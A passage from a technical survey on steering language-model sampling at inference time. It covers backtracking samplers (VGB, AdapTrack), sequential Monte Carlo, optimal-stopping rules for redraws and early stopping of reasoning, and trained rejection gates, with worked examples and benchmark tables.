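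In their second example, the base sampler writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target multiplies a response's probability by $e$ for every 1, so each digit should be 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer lags one digit behind, giving each prefix the value of the same prefix without its last digit. Candidates 0 and 1 therefore get the same score, and the supervisor writes 1 only half the time, as it would with no scorer. The KL divergence from the target is 0.12 per digit, or 12 over 100 digits, even though every estimate is within a factor of two of the true value.

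The scores contain the missing information, because the estimates for the next digit are 2.7 times lower after a 0 than after a 1. A supervisor that only moves forward can't use this information because it has already committed to the 0.

### VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, can go back. It treats generation as a random walk on the tree of prefixes. Let $\hat V$ be the scorer's estimate and $s$ the current prefix. At each step, the program does one of the following:

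- With probability 1/2, it stays at $s$.
- Otherwise it moves to a neighbour of $s$. Deleting the last token has weight $\hat V(s)$, and appending token $v$ has weight $p(v \mid s)\,\hat V(s,v)$. The program picks a move in proportion to these weights.

The prompt has no parent and a finished response has no children, so at either end the walk can only stay or go back the way it came. After a fixed number of steps, the program returns the current text if it is a finished response and otherwise starts over. The walk stays put half the time so that it doesn't alternate forever between even and odd lengths.

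In the delayed example, VGB moves backward 65% of the time after a 0 and 41% after a 1, so it removes more of the 0s. LATTS backtracks only when every attempt has failed. Botta and colleagues' program also backtracks, but an operator has to choose how far and how often.

Even with a perfect scorer, half of VGB's moves are deletions. This is because a prefix's true value is the average value one token later, so the weight of going back equals the total weight of going forward. Such a walk takes $H^2$ moves on average to first reach length $H$, or 10,000 moves for 100 tokens.

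### Why finished responses keep the right proportions

Wrong estimates along the way do not distort the long-run proportions of the finished responses. To see why, give the edge between each prefix $s$ and its parent the weight

$$w(s) = p(s)\,\hat V(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the base sampler writes $s$. If we multiply all of VGB's weights at $s$ by $p(s)$, the weight of going back becomes $w(s)$ and the weight of appending $v$ becomes $w(s,v)$. VGB therefore chooses among the edges at $s$ in proportion to their weights, and each edge has the same weight from both ends. In the long run, a walk of this kind spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its edges.

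A finished response $y$ has only one edge, with weight $p(y)\,\hat V(y)$. If the program uses the true weight of $y$ in place of the estimate $\hat V(y)$, the edge weight is exactly the target probability of $y$ before rescaling. Estimates for unfinished prefixes affect only how much time the walk spends on unfinished text.

Suppose the scorer gives both A and B a value of 0.5 in the two-token sampler, where the true values are 0.9 and 0.1:

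| Text | Total weight of its edges | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.25 + 0.25 | 25% |
| A | 0.25 + 0.45 | 35% |
| B | 0.25 + 0.05 | 15% |
| A, good | 0.45 | 22.5% |
| B, good | 0.05 | 2.5% |

When the walk is at a finished response, it is at the one starting with A 90% of the time, which is the correct proportion. Token-by-token rejection with the same scores would start with A only half the time.

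### What the theorems require

Rohatgi and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the program knows the true weight of every finished response, and that every other estimate is within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the true tilted value in either direction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, VGB then needs about

$$H^2 (1+\epsilon)^4 \log(1/\delta)$$

steps. At that point the text is a finished response with probability at least $1/(8(1+\epsilon)H)$, and the finished responses are within total variation distance $\delta$ of the target. Repeating the walk until it ends on a finished response brings the total to about $H^3$ steps. Making the walk stay longer at finished responses would reduce this to about $H^2$.

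In the three-letter example, the 10% error multiplies the bound on the number of steps by $1.1^4$, or about 1.46, regardless of length. The error adds computation, but the text stays close to the target.

Trained scorers are rarely accurate on every prefix, so a second theorem requires accuracy only on average. For prefixes drawn from the target, the average of $\hat V/V$ and the average of $V/\hat V$ must both be at most $1+\epsilon$, where $V$ is the true tilted value. The program no longer needs the true weights of finished responses, but the guarantee is much weaker. With 100 tokens and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees that for 90% of the responses drawn from the target, VGB gives the response at least about 1/58,000 of its target probability. The number of steps in this theorem grows with $H^5$.

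Even this average condition is stricter than what ordinary training provides. Scorers usually learn by minimising squared error, and Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which a small squared error in the soft value is not enough. The base sampler almost never starts with a 0, while the target does so half the time and then nearly always follows a secret string. After a 0, the scorer gives every partial text the value it would have if it matched the secret string so far. The scorer's average error is small because the base sampler rarely starts with a 0 and the target rarely leaves the string. But the scores contain no information about the string, so an algorithm without the true rewards can find it only by luck.

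### Experiments with VGB

In the experiments, the program stopped as soon as it reached a finished response, which saves time but means responses are no longer sampled in the exact proportions. In the two-token example with both values at 0.5, stopping early produces a response starting with A 79% of the time instead of 90%.

Delayed scores also arise in training. In one task, the base sampler writes digits in groups of four or five, and the last digit of each group records whether the preceding digits contain an odd number of ones. A string is acceptable only if the last digit of every group is 0. The scorer soon learned to give a low score to a last digit of 1, but took much longer to learn the odd-or-even rule that determines that digit. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found acceptable strings faster than token-by-token rejection, and its advantage grew with string length.

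The bracket experiment used the same kind of model as Botta and colleagues' test. The model was trained mostly on square brackets and then given an opening full of round ones. Each method generated 3,000 completions of 17 tokens without access to the true reward. The table includes a variant of VGB with *momentum*, which tends to keep moving in the same direction.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
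|---|---|---|---|
| Base sampler | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token rejection | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 eight-token blocks | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| One of 32 four-token blocks, drawn in proportion to value | 544 | 64.5% | 140 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Methods that always take the best candidate were accurate but repetitive, while methods that sample in proportion to value were varied but less accurate. VGB was both accurate and varied, but it was slow. A program can easily check whether finished brackets balance, so token-by-token rejection could retry until it succeeds. This would take about 29 steps per correct completion, compared with 422 for VGB.

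Retrying doesn't correct the distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues tested the distribution's accuracy separately on 12 openings, this time using the true reward at the end. They compared where opening brackets occurred with where they should occur. VGB's error was lower than that of token-by-token rejection on all 12, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. Whole-response rejection has no bias, but it took about 604 steps on average, while VGB took 416. VGB saves only about a third of the steps at this length, but whole-response rejection gets exponentially slower as responses get longer.

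The results on Python test cases were less clear. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the base sampler, VGB's distribution of list lengths was closer to the target (an error of 69.8 against 92.2). The gap is about twice its standard error. The two methods performed about equally on the types of objects in the lists and on the share of distinct test cases (37.4% and 37.0%).

The last experiment had no trained scorer. The same model had to write a one-sentence story of 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed unaided in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Masking every token with an "e" produced misspellings such as "hamburgars". VGB used the crude estimate $\alpha^{H-h}$ for any prefix of $h$ tokens without an "e" and zero for the rest. If the permitted next tokens have total probability $Z$, a move then goes backward with probability

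$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + Z}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the probability of backtracking is 25% when $Z = 0.9$ and 97% when $Z = 0.01$. VGB is therefore much more likely to backtrack when $Z$ drops sharply, the warning sign described earlier for grammar constraints. Rohatgi and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5. For a broad range of these values, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities.

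### AdapTrack

Masking causes the same problem in code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who needs the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. The model assigns a probability of 57.4% to `torch.matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, and 19.2% to its replacement, `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. It assigns only 0.2% to `torch.matrix_power`, which does something else.

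With masking, `matrix_power` becomes the most likely output, at 57.7%. The mask permits the first token, "matrix", because some valid names start that way, and the model picks it 60.5% of the time. Once it has written "matrix_", it puts 99.6% of its probability on "rank". The mask blocks "rank", and "power" is the most likely of the remaining tokens.

AdapTrack needs no trained scorer, because it builds its own estimates as it writes. For each prefix it visits, it estimates the probability that the base sampler's continuation will be valid. Prefixes it hasn't visited start at 1. After each new token, the program does the following:

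1. Check every possible next token and set the estimate for each invalid one to zero.
2. Update the estimates of all shorter prefixes, each of which is the average over its next tokens.
3. For each earlier token, divide its new probability by its old one. Keep the token with that probability, and otherwise replace it with a different one.

In the example, ruling out "rank" lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60.5% to 0.55%. The program therefore keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.5, or about 0.9%. Otherwise it switches to another first token, most likely the one that leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`.

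Li and colleagues prove that the relative probabilities are right for the sequences AdapTrack explores while decoding. Their theorem doesn't cover other sequences. In the two-token sampler, when the second token must be good, working through every case shows that responses start with A exactly 90% of the time, even when the program has visited only one branch.

They tested it on 419 functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. Version 2 still has these functions but under longer names, and they didn't state in the prompt which version was in use. They also collected 1,000 real uses of such functions from GitHub. HumanEval and MBPP are general programming tests, and the constraint for both was a type checker. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 Coder 7B's first answer was correct.

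| Test | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow functions, version 1 | 61.6% | 66.1% | 80.2% |
| TensorFlow functions, version 2 | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| GitHub examples | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

AdapTrack's largest gains are on a task designed so that valid and invalid names compete, and it improves less on ordinary programming. These answers came from greedy decoding, so they show that AdapTrack finds better permitted answers but don't show whether it samples them in the right proportions. A separate test on small formal languages compared 2,000 samples per problem with the model's own distribution. The average KL divergence was 9.97 for AdapTrack and 11.46 for masking. Both figures include the same unknown constant, so only the difference is meaningful. In this test, AdapTrack also reused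 estimates from earlier samples, which a program writing a single response can't do.

AdapTrack made 7.9 model calls per answer on the version 2 task, compared with 5.0 for masking. Limiting its backtracking to eight tokens barely reduced accuracy. But function names are only a few tokens long, so we can infer little from either result about mistakes that become apparent hundreds of tokens later.

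### Many prefixes in parallel

Backtracking is slow partly because each move depends on the one before. *Sequential Monte Carlo* explores alternatives in parallel instead, through the population resampling described earlier. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse this version:

1. Start with $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. Extend each copy by one token from the base sampler.
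3. Give each new prefix the weight $\hat V(\text{new})/\hat V(\text{old})$.
4. Draw $N$ prefixes in proportion to these weights, allowing repeats, and go back to step 2.
5. When the responses are complete, output one of them in proportion to its weight.

The weight is a ratio because the old prefix's estimate has already affected whether it survived the previous round.

For each length $h$, they measure the scorer's error by

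$$\chi^2_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat V}{V}\right]\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\hat V}\right] - 1$$

with both averages over prefixes drawn from the target. This is zero if the estimates are exact, or if they are all wrong by the same factor. The total variation distance from the target is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}}{N}}\left(H + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sqrt{\chi^2_h}\right)$$

where $C_{\text{act}}$ is the action-level coverage. In the three-letter example with a 10% error, $\chi^2_h$ is only 0.0023 at every length. Even so, to guarantee a distance of 0.1 for 100 letters, the formula requires about 1.6 million prefixes.

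Nearly all of that comes from the $H$ in the formula, which would remain with a perfect scorer. Golowich and colleagues show that this is partly a real weakness of the algorithm, because the number of prefixes must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{H}$ even when the values are exact. Token-by-token rejection needs only one prefix in that case.

Their modified algorithm, SMC-RS, combines the two methods. It picks a random prefix from the current population, extends it by one token and accepts the result with probability proportional to $\hat V(\text{new})/\hat V(\text{old})$. It repeats this until it has accepted $N$ prefixes. The $H$ and the coverage disappear from the bound, leaving

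$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\chi^2_h}$$

The three-letter example now needs about 2,200 prefixes for the same guarantee, which is probably still far more than necessary. With $N = 1$, SMC-RS is token-by-token rejection, and the formula gives a distance of 4.7 when the actual distance is 0.19.

If every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth, another version of sequential Monte Carlo needs a number of prefixes roughly proportional to $H$. It accepts or rejects the result of each complete run, and its total work grows roughly as $H^2$, like VGB's. But it can extend all the prefixes in parallel, so each run takes $H$ rounds of computation, whereas VGB makes about $H^2$ moves one after another.

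### When a good branch is gone for good

Sequential Monte Carlo only extends prefixes it still has, so it can't recover a good prefix once every copy is gone. Suppose the scorer in the two-token sampler gives A a value of 0.01 instead of 0.9, and correctly gives B 0.1. If half the prefixes start with A before resampling, A's expected share afterwards is 1 in 11. If any copy of A survives, later scores can correct the mistake. A good ending after A gets weight 1/0.01 = 100, compared with 10 after B, and with a large population this brings A's share back to 90%. The chance that no copy survives is 47% with 8 prefixes, 5% with 32, and almost zero with 100.

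Branches also disappear by chance, because random copying duplicates some prefixes and drops others even when all the weights are equal. If two branches each start with half of the population, one disappears after about $1.4N$ rounds on average, or 44 tokens for 32 prefixes. An early error is therefore most dangerous when the evidence against it comes late. If the scores become accurate only at token 200, a population of 32 will usually contain just one of the two branches by then.

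VGB can return to an undervalued branch at any time, although a low estimate makes it enter that branch less often. Neither algorithm can enter a branch whose estimate is exactly zero. This is why the theorems bound $V/\hat V$, which is infinite when a prefix with positive true value has an estimate of zero.

Some methods lose good branches even when every value estimate is right. Beam search always keeps the highest-scoring prefixes, and Rohatgi and colleagues give an example where this fails. The base sampler writes 20 random binary digits. A response that starts with 1 earns 1/512, and a response that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0 and nothing otherwise. The prefix value is therefore 1/512 after a 1 and 1/1,024 after a 0. A beam of up to 512 prefixes drops every prefix starting with 0 by the tenth digit, before the last ten digits can raise the value of any of them,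 so its final response earns 1/512. Sampling in proportion to reward starts with 0 a third of the time and earns more than 1/3 on average.

Golowich and colleagues also prove a limit for all methods that choose which prefixes to keep without using scores from later positions. Even if every estimate is within a factor of about 20 of the truth, any such method needs at least about $\log H/(4 \log\log H)$ prefixes to work for very long responses, where $H$ is the length in tokens. So no fixed number of prefixes is enough for every length. However, the limit is too low to matter at current response lengths, since it is only 1.3 prefixes at a million tokens.

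### Sampling error and correct answers

Golowich and colleagues tested the theory on a task where they knew the target exactly. The base sampler was Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt, and the target was the same model with another prompt, such as one asking for a story told as a news article. The true value of any prefix is then the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. With 32 prefixes, the sampling error was larger when the scorer was less accurate or when the target was further from the base sampler. The error fell as they raised the number of prefixes from 2 to 128, and was consistently lower than for best-of-N. Their measure of error compares only average log-probabilities under the two prompts, so it could miss other differences between the distributions.

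Sequential Monte Carlo also did well on mathematics. Golowich and colleagues ran it 100 times on each MATH500 problem, with a small Qwen model as the base sampler, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model as the scorer and 32 prefixes. It was at least as accurate as choosing the best of 32 independent solutions on the vast majority of problems, and the results on AIME problems were similar.

The theory did not explain this success. When they made the scorer's outputs more or less extreme on ten of the problems, a larger $\chi^2$ error often went with higher accuracy. They suspect that more extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some correct ones. Removing correct partial solutions increases the sampling error, but it does not lower accuracy if at least one correct solution survives.

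## When an intervention is worth its cost

An operator who only wants correct answers can ignore the target distribution and ask whether each rejection is likely to improve the result enough to justify the extra tokens. Optimal stopping theory gives an exact rule for this when the supervisor can only accept a candidate or generate another.

### Accept or pay for another draw

Let $v$ be the value of the pending candidate, meaning the expected final reward if the supervisor commits it, and let every redraw cost $c$. (In this section $c$ is a cost, not a candidate.) Both are in units of reward, so at $c = 0.01$ a redraw is worth paying for if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. If $v'$ is the value of a fresh candidate, the supervisor's best expected payoff $U(v)$ satisfies

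$$U(v) = \max\{\,v,\ \mathbb{E}[U(v')] - c\,\}$$

This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The first term is the payoff from accepting, and the second is the payoff from redrawing and then acting optimally.

With unlimited attempts, the second term doesn't depend on $v$, because every redraw starts again from the same prefix. Call this term $r$. The supervisor should accept whenever $v \ge r$, so $U(v') = \max(v', r)$. Substituting this into the definition of $r$ and rearranging gives

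$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ v' - r)] = c$$

The threshold is therefore the value at which the expected gain from one more draw equals its cost.

The textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* derives the same rule for someone selling a house who pays $c$ for each new offer. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold for accepting one is $1 - \sqrt{2c}$ for costs up to 1/2. At $c = 0.02$ the threshold is 0.8, which takes five offers on average to reach. Holding out for 0.9 takes ten offers on average and is only worthwhile if each one costs 0.005 or less.

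In the two-token sampler, suppose the supervisor can redraw only the first token. A has value 0.9 and B has value 0.1, so for a threshold between them the equation becomes $0.5(0.9 - r) = c$, and

$$r = 0.9 - 2c$$

When $c$ is below 0.4, this is above 0.1, so the supervisor rejects every B. On average it makes one redraw and earns $0.9 - c$, compared with 0.5 without supervision. When $c$ is above 0.4, it accepts the first draw.

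A sampler that aims to reproduce the base sampler's good responses in their original proportions should start with B 10% of the time. The reward-maximising rule never does so at any cost below 0.4. If a share $s$ of responses start with B, the payoff is

$$0.9 - c - (0.8 - 2c)\,s$$

This is linear in $s$, so the best share is at one end, either 0 or the base sampler's 50%. At $c = 0.1$, keeping B in 10% of responses lowers the payoff from 0.80 to 0.74. A KL penalty can make an intermediate share optimal because it is curved, but a penalty on redraws can't, so an operator who wants some variety in the output has to specify that separately.

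In practice the supervisor doesn't know the distribution of $v'$ in advance. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate the threshold while drawing complete responses. Their program keeps an upper confidence bound on $r$ and stops when the best reward so far exceeds it, so it draws more responses when the estimate is uncertain. Because reward models use very different scales for different prompts, the program compares each response's reward with the 99th percentile for that prompt. On two sets of dialogue and instruction prompts, the method matched the reward of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer responses. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, use Bayesian updating for the same purpose and report using up to 80% fewer responses.

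### Later interventions, caps and budgets

The values 0.9 and 0.1 assume that nobody intervenes after the first token, so they are the wrong numbers to compare if the supervisor can also redraw the second. Suppose the first token stands for a long passage that costs 0.1 to redraw, and the second for a short one that costs 0.01. Reaching a good ending takes an average of 0.11 redraws of the second token after A and nine after B, so the payoffs are 0.999 and 0.91.

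Now the supervisor should accept B and repair the ending. This earns 0.954 on average, while rejecting every B earns 0.899. A supervisor that relied on the prefix values would throw away long passages to avoid a problem it could easily fix later. Controlled decoding had the same flaw, because its values also did not account for the supervisor's later steering.

An attempt cap can lower the threshold, depending on the fallback. Russo (2023), in *Optimal Stopping*, analyses two versions of the selling problem with a deadline. In one, each rejected offer is gone for good, and in the other the seller can return to the best offer so far. He discounts later payments instead of charging for each offer, but the argument carries over. Here are the thresholds for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a cost of 0.02 per redraw:

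| Redraws left | Fallback commits the last candidate | Fallback commits the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the supervisor may have to commit a poor last draw, it should accept lower-value draws as it approaches the cap on redraws. If it can commit the best candidate so far, a redraw can't leave it with a worse one, so it should redraw whenever the expected improvement justifies another draw. This decision depends on the best value so far, not on the number of redraws left.

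If the supervisor has a fixed number of rejections for the whole response, each one must bring a larger benefit to be worth using, because the supervisor might need it later. Suppose half of all first steps are clumsy and multiply the chance of success by 0.9, while the second step is right half the time. The supervisor has one redraw and no penalty for using it. After a clumsy first step, it succeeds 47.5% of the time if it redraws that step and 67.5% of the time if it saves the redraw for the second step. With unlimited redraws and no penalty, it should reject the clumsy step.

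### Labels for Self-Step Rejection

Nobody can calculate these values exactly for a real language model, so a practical supervisor has to learn when to reject. Self-Step Rejection learns this without a separate verifier. It starts from what Xiong and colleagues call *recoverability*, which is the prefix value when the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They point out that rejection is useful only if accepted candidates have higher recoverability on average than ordinary draws from the same prefix.

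The obvious way to label a step is to measure recoverability before and after it, by having the base sampler finish the solution many times from each point. The trouble is that most changes are too small to detect this way. In one solution by Qwen3-14B, estimated recoverability fell from 0.891 to 0.188, yet no single step had a statistically clear effect. The average change was about −0.05. To detect a difference $\delta$ between two success rates near $\mu$, with an 80% chance of finding it, the number of completions at each point must be about

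$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\delta^2}$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives roughly 1,600 completions, while detecting the total drop of 0.70 takes about eight. Across the five benchmarks, 16 completions at each point resolved 24.0% of the differences between neighbouring points for Qwen3-14B, 18.7% for gpt-oss-20b and 2.3% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Xiong and colleagues therefore label steps by the accumulated loss since the start of the problem. They call these *first-passage labels*, and the procedure is as follows:

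1. Estimate the recoverability of the bare problem and set a barrier at 70% of it. For a problem with recoverability 0.8, the barrier is 0.56.
2. After each step of a sampled solution, estimate recoverability from eight completions. If the result is too close to the barrier to call, add more, up to 16.
3. Label the step "accept" if the estimate is clearly above the barrier. If it is still unclear, leave the step out.
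4. Label the first step that is clearly below the barrier "reject", and stop.

The labels stop at the crossing because every later step has low recoverability, including sensible steps that follow a bad one. "Clearly" means by more than one standard error, a lenient standard. A prefix just above the barrier has nearly a one in six chance of appearing clearly below it on each test, so some "reject" labels must be wrong.

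Xiong and colleagues also tested whether redrawing a candidate could help. They drew 27 usable candidates from one prefix and completed each 16 times. The median recoverability was 0.938, and only two candidates were at or below 0.5. Across the three models, 6.0–11.5% of candidates were significantly worse than the best one from the same prefix. Under the threshold rule, a supervisor should therefore rarely reject, because redrawing gains almost nothing except for the few bad candidates, where it gains a lot.

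### Training the gate

The supervisor, or *gate*, is the base sampler's own network with a small set of extra weights. The program switches these weights on to judge a candidate and off to generate text, so the base sampler doesn't change. To judge a candidate, the program gives the network the problem, the prefix, the candidate and a marker. It subtracts the logit for "−" from the logit for "+" to get the acceptance logit $z$, then converts $z$ to a score between 0 and 1.

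Training on the labels alone has a loophole. Hard problems and late steps go wrong more often, so a gate can predict many labels correctly without being able to tell two candidates for the same step apart. To close it, Xiong and colleagues draw several candidates from the same prefix near the crossing. For each pair with one accepted candidate $i$ and one rejected candidate $j$, they add the loss

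$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(z_i - z_j)}\right)$$

This is small only if the gate scores the accepted candidate well above the rejected one. The problem and prefix are identical for both, so they can't help the gate distinguish the two candidates.

A second stage of training uses final answers. For each problem, the program writes eight solutions, with the gate accepting or rejecting at random according to its scores. Each solution earns 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and every decision in it gets a weight equal to that reward minus the average of the eight. If six are correct, decisions in those six get a weight of 0.25 and decisions in the other two get −0.75. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the weights are zero. Training then makes decisions with positive weights more likely.

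This stage partly corrects the problem with prefix values described above. Recoverability assumes the base sampler finishes alone, while these rewards come from solutions in which the gate continued to intervene. A cap of 8 attempts per step and a budget of 12 rejections per solution limit token use, both in training and when the system is used. The reward itself does not penalize tokens.

In practice, the gate accepts every candidate whose score reaches a fixed threshold. If all eight attempts fail, the program commits the one with the highest score, and once the budget runs out, it accepts every candidate. A constant threshold suits this fallback, as in the last column of the table above. The threshold should depend on the remaining budget, but the gate doesn't receive that number. This probably does little harm, since Qwen3-14B exhausted the budget on only 3.0% of problems and reached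 the attempt cap on 0.4% of steps.

### How well Self-Step Rejection works

Xiong and colleagues tested Self-Step Rejection on the same three models and five problem sets as LATTS, with 293 problems in all. The table gives average accuracy, weighting each problem set equally. The numbers in brackets are tokens generated relative to a single unsupervised solution.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
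|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 54.5% (1.00) | 25.1% (1.00) | 56.7% (1.00) |
| Random rejection | 54.5% (1.14) | 20.9% (1.26) | 60.3% (1.14) |
| LATTS | 56.2% (1.14) | 24.8% (1.12) | 56.3% (1.11) |
| Self-Step Rejection | 64.6% (1.21) | 30.5% (1.40) | 66.8% (1.28) |
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 62.4% (8.11) | 30.2% (8.06) | 70.6% (7.34) |
| Best method using complete solutions | 65.1% (8.24) | 32.5% (8.06) | 70.6% (7.34) |

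Self-Step Rejection scored 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points higher than sampling without a supervisor and used 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens. It beat LATTS by 5.7 to 10.5 points.

Random rejection is a useful control because it shouldn't change accuracy. A constant acceptance probability cancels out of the formula for the committed text, so random rejection only wastes tokens. The measured changes were 0, −4.2 and +3.6 points, which suggests that differences of about four points can arise by chance. The published scores for random rejection and LATTS are all whole multiples of 1/30 or 1/33, even on the two sets of 100 problems. The paper describes its results as averages over three runs, but the scores for these two baselines seem to come from a single run on about 30 problems per set. The comparison with LATTS is therefore less precise than the reported decimals suggest. The gain over no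 supervisor is more convincing because accuracy rose for every model on all five sets.

Majority voting was clearly better than Self-Step Rejection only for gpt-oss-20b, where it led by 3.8 points. A version that stops voting early reached 70.1% with 4.68 times the tokens of a single solution. For the other two models, the leading methods also generated eight solutions but had a model choose among them, and led by 0.5 and 2.0 points. An operator who has the compute to generate eight solutions should probably still do so.

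Once the gate is trained, using the supervisor takes much less computation than majority voting. A test run with Qwen3-14B took 1.26 hours with the supervisor, 1.09 hours without it, and 8.81 hours with majority voting. But training took about 200 hours per model. Ignoring differences in hardware, switching from voting would recover that time after about 8,000 problems.

On Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.0% without the method's second stage of training and to 58.5% without the same-prefix pairs. Labelling every step below the barrier "reject" lowered it most, to 57.1%, and raised the token count to 1.62 times that of a single solution. A gate trained on these labels would tend to keep rejecting sensible steps after an early mistake, when redrawing can no longer undo that mistake.

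Xiong and colleagues set the gate's threshold to reject about 17.8% of candidates. Raising the target rejection rate from 7.5% to 17.8% added 4.3 points of accuracy and used as many extra tokens as 0.14 solutions. Raising it further to 30% added only 0.1 points and used another 0.16 solutions' worth of tokens. At almost any price per token, an operator would stop near 17.8%.

### Choosing settings with partial information

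A supervisor can also put in effort before the model samples a token, as Su and colleagues' decoding adapter does by choosing a temperature for each one. The adapter receives only a compressed summary of the model's activations, so it can fail to distinguish prefixes that call for different temperatures. Su and colleagues therefore treat the process as partially observable.

In the two-token sampler, an adapter that can distinguish A from B can approach a success rate of 0.75, as shown earlier. If its only input is the entropy of the next token, a standard measure of uncertainty, the success rate stays at 0.5. The next-token probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 after A and 0.1 and 0.9 after B, so the entropy is identical and the adapter can't use it to distinguish A from B.

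Su and colleagues found similar results on MATH. An adapter given only entropy scored 72.0%, about the same as the best fixed temperature, while the full adapter exceeded 80%. Including the number of remaining tokens in the adapter's input raised its gain over the best fixed setting from about 6 points to about 10. This fits the earlier argument for keeping counters in the state, although a remaining-token count is a different counter from a rejection budget.

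### Deciding when to stop thinking

Reasoning models often continue long after they could have given the right answer. At the end of each paragraph, a supervisor can stop the reasoning and ask for an answer, or pay for more. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, write the Bellman equation for this choice. Let $A(s)$ be the chance of a correct answer if reasoning stops at prefix $s$, let $s'$ be the prefix one paragraph later, and let the extra tokens cost $k$. Then

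$$U(s) = \max\{\,A(s),\ \mathbb{E}[U(s') - k]\,\}$$

Continuing, unlike redrawing, leads to a new prefix, so the stopping threshold differs at every point. Many earlier methods stop as soon as the estimated chance of a correct answer reaches a fixed level. Ehab and colleagues prove that the best fixed level can be worse than the optimal rule by any factor, even when the supervisor knows $A(s)$ exactly.

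Suppose the chance of a correct answer is now 0.5 on every problem, and each further paragraph reduces the reward by 0.1. On half the problems, the next paragraph settles the answer. On the rest, ten more paragraphs leave the chance at 0.5. The best rule continues only on the first kind, for an average reward of 0.7. A fixed level must treat both kinds alike, so its average reward is 0.5 if it stops and 0.2 if it continues.

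To train their supervisor, Ehab and colleagues cut off recorded solutions after every paragraph, made the model answer at that point and graded the answer. They could then calculate the expected payoff of any stopping rule without generating new solutions. The trained supervisor shortened reasoning by 20–60% with little loss of accuracy, but they had to train a separate one for each token price.

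Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, avoid most of this retraining. Their system, BELT, predicts four things at each possible stopping point:

- whether an answer now would be correct,
- whether the answer at the natural end would be correct,
- whether a correct answer will be available at any later point,
- whether an answer now would match the one at the natural end.

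BELT's predictions do not depend on the price of a token, but the value of continuing does, because it depends on when the supervisor will stop later. Ni and colleagues therefore fit a small stopping rule for each price, on top of the predictions. On five sets of mathematics problems unlike the training data, BELT cut tokens by 41% for Qwen3-1.7B and 51% for OLMo-3-7B-Think without reducing average accuracy.

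OS-Pruner saved 26% and 46% under the same condition, though its Qwen result varied enormously between training runs. When accuracy was allowed to fall by one point, the two methods saved almost the same amount on Qwen, 46% and 45%. BELT's advantage is clearer in training. For OLMo, it needed about 1/55 of the GPU time that OS-Pruner used to cover five prices.

### Allocating computation across several solutions

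When the supervisor can run several solutions at once, it also has to decide which to continue, which to drop and whether to start more. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, treat this as a decision process whose state is the whole tree of text generated so far. An action picks the prefixes to extend by one token. If it picks $n$ different prefixes, it costs

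$$\beta\,(\alpha n + 1 - \alpha)$$

where $\beta$ sets the overall price and $\alpha$ sets how much total computation counts relative to waiting time.

ZIP-RC trains the language model to predict, at every token, its final reward and remaining length. The predictions come from logits for unused vocabulary entries, so they need no second model. The model predicts a distribution because the average reward doesn't determine whether another solution is worth starting. For example, a second solution adds nothing if each is certain to score 0.5, but if each is equally likely to score 0 or 1, the better of two independent solutions scores 0.75 on average.

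Finding the best action exactly would require knowing how the supervisor will act at every later token. ZIP-RC instead compares simple plans that run each chosen prefix until it finishes or reaches a preset length, then keep the best result. It follows the most promising plan for one token and then plans again. Dropping long solutions saves tokens but loses any reward they would have earned, so the method needs the *joint* distribution of reward and length.

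ZIP-RC beat majority voting by 11 to 13 points on AIME 2024 across three small models, but by only 1 to 6 points on the much easier GSM8K. The two methods used similar resources, measured as 90% waiting time and 10% computation. This weighting favours ZIP-RC, which runs up to eight solutions in parallel, over a vote among three. ZIP-RC's predictions at the start of a solution were fairly rough. Their total variation distance from distributions estimated with 256 real completions was 0.45 to 0.48, although some of that comes from sampling noise in the estimates.

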